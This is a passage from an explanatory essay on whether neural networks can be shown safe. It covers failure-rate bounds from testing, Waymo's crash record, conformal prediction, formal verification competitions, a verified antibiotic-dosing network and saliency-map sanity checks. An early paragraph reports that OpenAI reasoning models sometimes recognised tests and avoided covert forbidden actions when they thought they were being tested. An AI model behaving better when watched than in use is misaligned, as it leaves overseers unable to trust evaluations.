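which is 0.5%, or fifty times the developer's bound. More tests of the old kind would make the claimed bound lower and leave the true rate where it is. For the claim to survive a region where the network fails half the time, that region must supply no more than one real input in 5,000. The developer would have to know the mix of real inputs to that precision, and few people do.

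Some language models can also recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that a situation looked like a test. The models were less likely to take covert, forbidden actions when they classified the situation as a test. They may therefore behave better in tests than in use, even on otherwise identical tasks.

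Test cases can also lack independence for more ordinary reasons. If 30,000 X-rays come from 300 patients, and the network tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than 300 independent cases would. The bound on the failure rate is then about 1%.

Daniels and Tudor give an example of a system whose behavior changes over time. A program that mishandles leap days starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, so the bound puts its failure rate below about one in 11,700 hours, but it fails the next day. They also point out that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. For a network, this includes retraining.

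Testing can establish a failure rate only if testers notice every failure. An engineer can check a shutdown decision against the written pressure rule, but a diagnosis may have to be checked against a radiologist's label, which may itself be wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a test against them can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000, because the wrong labels would outnumber the failures by 100 to one.

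Daniels and Tudor go further and reject failure rates for software, since a program's faults are there from the start and do not arise by chance, as wear in a bearing does. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also does not assign software a failure rate, while the industrial standard IEC 61508 allows statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people are uncertain about which inputs will arrive and which faults remain, and that probability is the natural way to express this. They seem to be right. But the examples that Daniels and Tudor collect still show how a clean record can make software look safer than it is, and they give no support for claiming a tighter bound than $3/n$ from testing.

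### Driving, the most favourable case

Driving is about the best case for statistical evidence. Cars cover enormous distances, a serious crash is hard to miss, and the results can be compared with human drivers' records. Most importantly, the evidence can come from real use, because a company can count the crashes its cars have in service.

Even here the numbers are large. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure bound gives

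$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has nearly covered that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

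| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but chance cannot plausibly explain all of it.

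The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected at the human crash rate, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The choice of human baseline matters a good deal. The human rate for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo uses local figures and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It follows peer-reviewed methods that its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury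 crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The baseline covers all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average traffic. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a taxi would want a comparison with similar drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that also used a stricter baseline of recent models with newer safety features. Injury claims were 90% lower than for those models and 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general, so older cars explain little of the difference.

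Waymo selected and published these figures itself, though it bases them on crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran an outside check. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers used the federal reports but counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that count, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own injury figure.

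Results for all reportable crashes varied widely by city: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported also takes judgement. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Together, these records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets, but they are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. A single death in the record would raise the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

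The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. A good record in Phoenix does not establish that the cars are safe in a Chicago snowstorm, just as a network's score at two hospitals does not establish its accuracy at a third. Waymo also combines the miles driven by every version of its software. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it violates the assumption that the system does not change, so the latest version may be better or worse than the total suggests. Waymo relies on separate checks before it releases each version.

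### Conformal prediction

Testing gives one error rate for a whole system. A hospital might prefer an estimate of uncertainty for each patient, but a network's own probabilities are not reliable enough for this. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, uses those probabilities to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%.

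The common version needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, the developer calculates a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the network finds the correct label $y$ surprising. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to $y$. The developer then sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

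as a threshold $\hat q$. The brackets mean "round up", and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the developer will accept. For a new input $x$, the set contains every label that is no more surprising than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th score. If that score is 0.92, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 8%. The set might contain one diagnosis for a clear case and four for a doubtful one.

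The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,Y \in C(X)\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X$ is the new input and $Y$ its correct label. The proof is short. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 999 others, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It falls in one of the first 950 with a probability of 95% (ties can only help), and in all those cases the set contains the correct diagnosis. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how good it is. A poor network still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are so large that they are of little use.

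This guarantee is valid and easy to obtain, but it holds only on average. Suppose 90% of patients have common conditions, and their sets contain the right diagnosis 99% of the time, while the other 10% have rare conditions, and their sets contain it only 59% of the time. The average is 95%, as promised, but patients with rare conditions can't tell from the guarantee that it hardly applies to them. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if they know the groups and have enough examples of each.

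The guarantee also requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this requirement, but new examples from a different hospital usually violate it. The marker-reading network was right 90% of the time at hospitals A and B. If a developer calibrates it there for 85% coverage, each set will contain just the diagnosis that the marker suggests. At the third hospital, the sets will contain the right diagnosis only 30% of the time.

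Conformal prediction does not overcome the shortage of data on rare failures either. To set $\alpha$ to one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 labelled examples. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only safe set is the one that contains every possible answer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the danger comes from inputs unlike those in the tests, a second program could detect them and pass them to a person. The simplest detector flags any input for which the network's highest predicted probability is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and it works better than chance on many image sets.

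It can also fail badly, because a network's confidence may be highest for the inputs furthest from its training data. Suppose a one-neuron shutdown network's confidence rises as the pressure moves away from 2,385 psig. A reading of 10,000 psig almost certainly comes from a broken transmitter, yet the network will give it a higher confidence than any record in its training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for networks built from the most common type of neuron, confidence in some answer approaches 100% as an input moves further and further from the training data in almost any direction.

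Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and to flag improbable inputs. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Later detectors do better on such tests, but researchers choose the unfamiliar images, and no one can collect a sample that covers everything that might go wrong in use.

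Even a good detector leaves some of the risk. The network described earlier fails on half of the 1% of inputs that come from an untested region. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the inputs from that region and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, and the network gets two or three of the other five wrong. The failure rate is twenty times lower than without the detector, but still more than twice the target of one in 10,000. The detector also raises 495 false alarms, so 84% of its warnings are mistaken, and the people who handle them may start to ignore them.

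Some failures occur on images that look familiar. At the third hospital, the X-rays may look just like hospital A's, down to the marker in the corner. The only difference may be the proportion of patients who have pneumonia, which no single image can show. Staff could compare the network's diagnoses with the correct ones, but the correct diagnoses usually arrive later, if at all. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, names this lack of known correct answers during use as the main limit on monitoring.

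## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Nearly all of a network's possible inputs remain untried, however many tests it passes. Formal verification aims to cover them with a mathematical proof. A program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in a set $X$ gives an output with some stated property, or else to find a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lacks that property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Showing that no counterexample exists is harder, and the difficulty appears even in a network with two neurons.

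### A proof by hand

A ReLU neuron, the kind that verifiers handle best, outputs its weighted sum $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, which is $\max(0,z)$. Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\quad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. It is true, because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, which can't exceed 1.

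The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of possible values through each step. Since $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both be 1, which would require $x_1-x_2$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases makes the bound exact. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1-x_2\le 1$. If $x_1<x_2$, then $h_1=0$ and $y=x_2-x_1\le 1$. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1.

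A verifier can sometimes avoid the split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method named CROWN, which bounds each neuron by straight lines and so keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. If $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

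In the example, $z=x_1-x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1. The formula gives $h_1\le(1+z)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-z)/2$, and the two bounds add up to 1. But each bound is loose in the middle of the range. At $z=0$, the first allows $h_1$ to be as high as 0.5, when the true value is 0. In a deep network this slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split after all.

Each split on a neuron can double the number of cases, so $n$ splits can produce $2^n$. For 300 neurons that is about $2\times10^{90}$, more than any computer could check. The actual number is often far smaller. In the example, the sign of $x_1-x_2$ determines whether each of the two neurons is on or off, leaving two cases instead of four. In larger networks, the bounds may show that many neurons stay on or stay off throughout $X$, and those need no split.

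### ACAS Xu and the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues applied this approach to a realistic task in 2017 with a verifier named Reluplex. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons, and it split a neuron into cases only when it could not determine the neuron's value another way.

Katz and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as their test case. Its developers had condensed a table of more than two gigabytes into 45 networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues could therefore define exact properties in physical terms. One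 was that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

Some of the original proofs took days, and some runs never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three verifiers have since settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The verifiers proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks break some of the properties researchers have written for them.

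Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing that a verifier could solve a famous kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes a long list of clauses true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" as

$$1-\max(0,\,c-a-b),$$

which is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, and 1 otherwise. The sum over all the clauses reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true. (Extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

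This result concerns the worst case, and real networks may be easier to verify. Even puzzles are often manageable. VNN-COMP included 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers got all 100 right. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of bounding them, gave 33 answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP gives every team the same budget for hardware, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN, which had won each year since 2021, came first again with 1,567 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and the French tool PyRAT with 1,228. α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and works on thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The table shows how it did on six of the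 25 sets of problems. "Settled" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a region of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate is valid in every state of a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
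| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in a range | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

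The two sets with the lowest success rates exclude problems that a simple method could already solve, so those figures understate what the tool can do on ordinary images. Still, the table shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have about 2,000 times fewer weights than VGG16 but were much harder. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within $X$ matters more. If only a few pixels of an image can change, most neurons in VGG16 may never switch. Another set of problems in the competition, ReluSplitter, uses networks rewritten to have more neurons that can switch while computing the same function. This makes the proofs harder, and α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of the problems.

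Sources disagree about the largest network anyone has verified, partly because they count different things. VGG16 has 138 million weights but, in its standard layout, only about 13.6 million neurons, because its early layers reuse each weight at thousands of positions in the image. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can handle "more than 1M neurons" for robustness, and describes anything beyond a few million as still a challenge. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of up to 68 million "nodes" for the verifier Marabou. That is probably a count of weights too, since the largest of the competition's image-generating networks has 68 million weights. All of these figures describe networks for which a tool settled some properties over some set of inputs, and nobody has proved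 VGG16 correct.

Memory is now a practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers must fit all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor, and they tried dividing them between two. One method halved peak memory but made the bounds useless for deeper networks, shifting them by as much as 792 units. Another left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on networks with very wide layers. That saving is useful, but it isn't enough to make verifying large language models, with their billions of weights, practical.

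### The verified network and the one that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of $x/(|x|+1)$, a function some networks use in their neurons. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as $x$ rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output never decreases would therefore not hold for the function as a computer evaluates it.

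Rounding errors this small matter only when a property holds or fails by a very small margin. Manino and colleagues translated some earlier competition problems into C, a common programming language, and could still reproduce the counterexamples for all but two of 208 false properties. But an attacker can look for the inputs where rounding does matter, and proving a property of the actual program is much harder. When the researchers gave eight leading software verifiers 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools on average returned a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest.

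A network can also change before it reaches the verifier. Developers usually export it from the software that trained it into a standard format, ONNX. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that this step can alter details such as how a network pads the edges of an image, in which case the proof applies to a slightly different network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar gap in the language that researchers use to state properties. The first version of the language did not precisely define what a property meant or let researchers specify whether the numbers were real or rounded. The new version fixes both problems, but ONNX itself still lacks a formal definition.

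The verifier may also be wrong. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 problems to VNN-COMP in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. Its own tool found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth overall, reported 18. The main scoring gave both tools points for these results. Because some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another, the organisers added a second scoring that tolerated rounding differences of up to one millionth. It counted 12 more errors for NeuralSAT and 18 more for CORA.

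Disagreement between tools also exposes mistakes. On the CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported proofs of 190 out of 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. A likely reason is that NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which scales well but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A better remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. For the two-neuron network, the proof would contain the split on $x_1-x_2$ and, for each case, the inequalities that rule out a counterexample. In the first case, adding $x_1\le1$ and $-x_2\le0$ gives $y\le1$, which contradicts $y>1.5$. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possible input and that the sums are right.

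These records can be enormous for real networks. Removing steps that the final proof did not use shortened them by 37–82% on average but made the verifier 7–20% slower (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*). VNN-COMP does not yet require such records, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

### Small changes to one image

The most common property is local robustness. For an image $x_0$ that the network labels correctly, it requires the same label for every image $x$ with

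$$|x_i-(x_0)_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every colour value } i.$$

The vision transformer problems use $\varepsilon=1/255$, so each colour value can move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, one proof covers about $10^{1466}$ images, far more than any test could. But these are only about one part in $10^{5932}$ of all possible images of that size, and they look identical to a person.

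This kind of proof doesn't apply to the next patient's X-ray, and it can succeed for a network that has learned the wrong thing. The network described earlier that diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's marker would probably be very robust, since tiny changes in brightness don't turn one marker into another.

*Science of Safe AI* makes the related criticism that work on robustness concentrates on artificial changes of this sort, while real cameras have to work in rain and fog. Researchers have tried to verify more realistic changes, but so far only on a very small scale. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and three tools settled all 72 of its problems. Those proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can produce, which may not include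 all the ones that people write.

### No exact definition of a pedestrian

To prove that its network detects every pedestrian, a carmaker would need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. No such definition exists, just as none exists for the cats mentioned earlier, so even a much faster verifier would not help.

One way around the difficulty is to use another network to supply the missing definition. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the two distances roughly agree. Three tools settled all 21 problems, but a proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other, so it doesn't cover a car in fog if neither network can represent one.

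The same problem arises with text. Another problem set covers tasks such as detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier takes several rewordings of a sentence, finds the smallest box that contains their lists of numbers, and checks whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems and found counterexamples in 647. It is hard to know how much these results matter, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

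### A dose limit that can be written down

Some medical tasks have exact limits. The antibiotic vancomycin treats severe infections, but too little fails to cure the patient and too much can damage the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Their specification is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long treatment lasts.

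A verifier for networks can't prove this alone, because it checks one decision at a time and knows nothing about how the body removes a drug. Sirman and colleagues therefore divided the problem in two. A standard equation gives the concentration at time $t$ after a single dose $D$:

$$C(t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the body absorbs and removes the drug and $V$ is the volume it spreads through. The concentration peaks at $t^*=\ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$, where it equals $mD$ with $m=e^{-k_e t^*}/V$. For a given patient $m$ is a fixed number, so doubling the dose doubles the peak. If $f(c)$ is the dose that the network chooses at concentration $c$, it is enough to prove that

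$$c+m\,f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

For instance, if the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the next dose may add at most 6 at its peak. This condition involves only one decision and no curves, so Marabou can check it for all permitted temperatures, blood counts, ages and weights.

The rest of the argument is by induction. Each new dose keeps the total within the limit. If doses are at least $t^*$ apart, the contributions of all the earlier doses are falling by the time of the next one. The total is then still within the limit, and the same step applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this part in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

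The result covers an unlimited number of doses, which testing could not do, but it holds only under restrictive conditions. The equation treats the body as one well-mixed container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. As written, the total includes only the doses that the network gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same induction would extend to it. Near the limit, the proof counts any dose below a small threshold as zero. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

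The specification also doesn't require the treatment to work, so a network that gave every patient a dose too small to work would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections, because their aim was to demonstrate the method. Their work does show that verification can work in medicine when the danger can be measured and an equation relates the network's decision to that measurement.

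### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

A general verifier does not use knowledge of how a network solves its task. Someone who knows the method can sometimes write a much shorter proof. For the modular addition network, the proof uses trigonometry instead of checking all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied proofs about small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the longest proof runs the network on each. But the researchers knew roughly how the networks worked. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number with the most attention. A shorter proof can therefore bound how strongly the attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works,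 without running every combination.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random seeds. Each proof guarantees a minimum value for one statistic, the network's accuracy. Writing shorter proofs required more understanding of the network's mechanism, and proofs that described the mechanism more faithfully could guarantee higher accuracy.

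The main obstacle was noise, the small discrepancies between a trained network's weights and any simple description of its mechanism. These discrepancies are always present, and a proof has to assume the worst about each one. The worst cases add up, even though most of the discrepancies actually cancel out. The networks in the study were tiny and had a single layer. A large language model would have far more noise to bound, and the proof would have to start from a description of the model's mechanism, which nobody has yet.

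### Checking each answer

An alternative is to leave the network unverified and check every answer it gives. This works well in mathematics. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if its small core program verifies each step. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The check guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to make sure it is the right statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Specifications need the same care when AI writes software together with a proof that it works. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Someone must also think to require that the output contain the same items as the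 input.

Outside mathematics, checking answers is practical wherever a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. VNN-COMP includes networks that propose how much electricity each power station should generate. The best verifier settled 63 of 69 properties about how far such proposals could break the physical limits. A grid operator could also check each proposal using the power flow equations and reject it if a line would overload. This requires no proof about the network, but the operator needs a backup plan for when a proposal fails. Runtime guards on physical equipment use the same idea.

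### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal extends this approach to powerful general systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that AI in high-stakes uses should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they say requires three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

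The vancomycin study has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the drug equation, its specification is the safe limit, and its verifier is Marabou and Rocq together. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make the work feasible at larger scales by helping to build the world models and find the proofs.

Andrew Dickson replied later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His central objection is that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee the behaviour of a model of the world but not of the world itself. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, he argued that scientists have no model accurate enough to support a strong guarantee and can't measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon. Even with a proof about a physical device, a customer can't tell from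 the proof alone whether the device they have is the one it describes, so someone has to inspect the device repeatedly.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on the world model. They suggest making the model conservative, for instance by representing its uncertainty, so that the proof holds across a range of possible worlds. This helps with uncertain quantities, such as how quickly a patient's kidneys remove a drug, but it helps less with effects that nobody has thought to include.

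Dickson is right that no proof can be better than its model, but all engineering calculations share this weakness, and they are still worth doing. The vancomycin proof reduces a question about endless sequences of doses to whether one equation describes the patient, which doctors can test with blood samples. Engineers have similarly well-tested equations for the pressure in a reactor. Nobody has a world model of that quality for an AI system that can write software, persuade people and order laboratory supplies, and a verifier cannot work without one.

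## When a network fails, can anyone find out why?

Tests miss rare failures, and proofs cover only what someone can specify, so some of a network's errors will first appear in use. The third risk Brynjolfsson and McAfee described was that people would then struggle to work out what went wrong. Programmers have a well-tried routine for tracing faults in written code, but it doesn't work on a network.

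Suppose a written shutdown program leaves a reactor running at 2,400 psig. An engineer can run it again on the same four readings, one line at a time, and compare each intermediate result with what it should be. The first wrong result leads to the faulty line, where someone has perhaps typed 2,835 instead of 2,385. That line explains the failure and also predicts others, because the program will ignore every pressure between the two numbers. (Faults that depend on timing, or on several programs acting together, can be much harder to find.)

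Suppose a trained network makes the same mistake. The engineer can rerun the network too, and can record every multiplication. But nobody decided what the fortieth neuron should output, so the engineer has no correct intermediate results to compare with. Say the last neuron adds up 200 numbers and gets −0.02, when any positive total would have shut the reactor down. Removing any one of several dozen negative numbers might tip the total above zero, so any of them could equally be called the cause. Because no single line is wrong, researchers look for other kinds of explanation.

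### Heat maps

For a network that classifies images, the most familiar explanation is a heat map. The method takes the network, one image and one possible answer, and returns a number for each pixel that is supposed to measure how much the pixel mattered. The simplest version uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $S(x)$ is the network's score for the answer. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets brighter. For a network that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map is just $(w_1, w_2)$. For the network that diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's marker, a good map should light up the corner of the X-ray.

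People long judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them to over 95% accuracy, which a network can reach only by memorising the examples. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

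The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained network.

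Some popular methods fell in between. They multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black background gets zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of the object survives. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, a person could still make out the bird, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

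*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop also passed. So a method that fails the test on one task may still be useful on another. But a hospital can't easily tell whether a method works on its own X-rays.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

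Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a map would also alert anyone to a hidden shortcut. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

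They built such networks by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then scored the similarity between heat maps, where about 0.3 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

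When the image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, scoring between 0.47 and 0.88 depending on the task and method. The maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map, scoring between 0.41 and 0.81. On the dog breed task, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. If the engineer looks only at images without a tag, the map has no tag to highlight. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

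The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the network's answers, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of them, so explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject the network. Among people who were warned, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how far an answer depends on a concept that the user defines, so the user has to think of the shortcut first.

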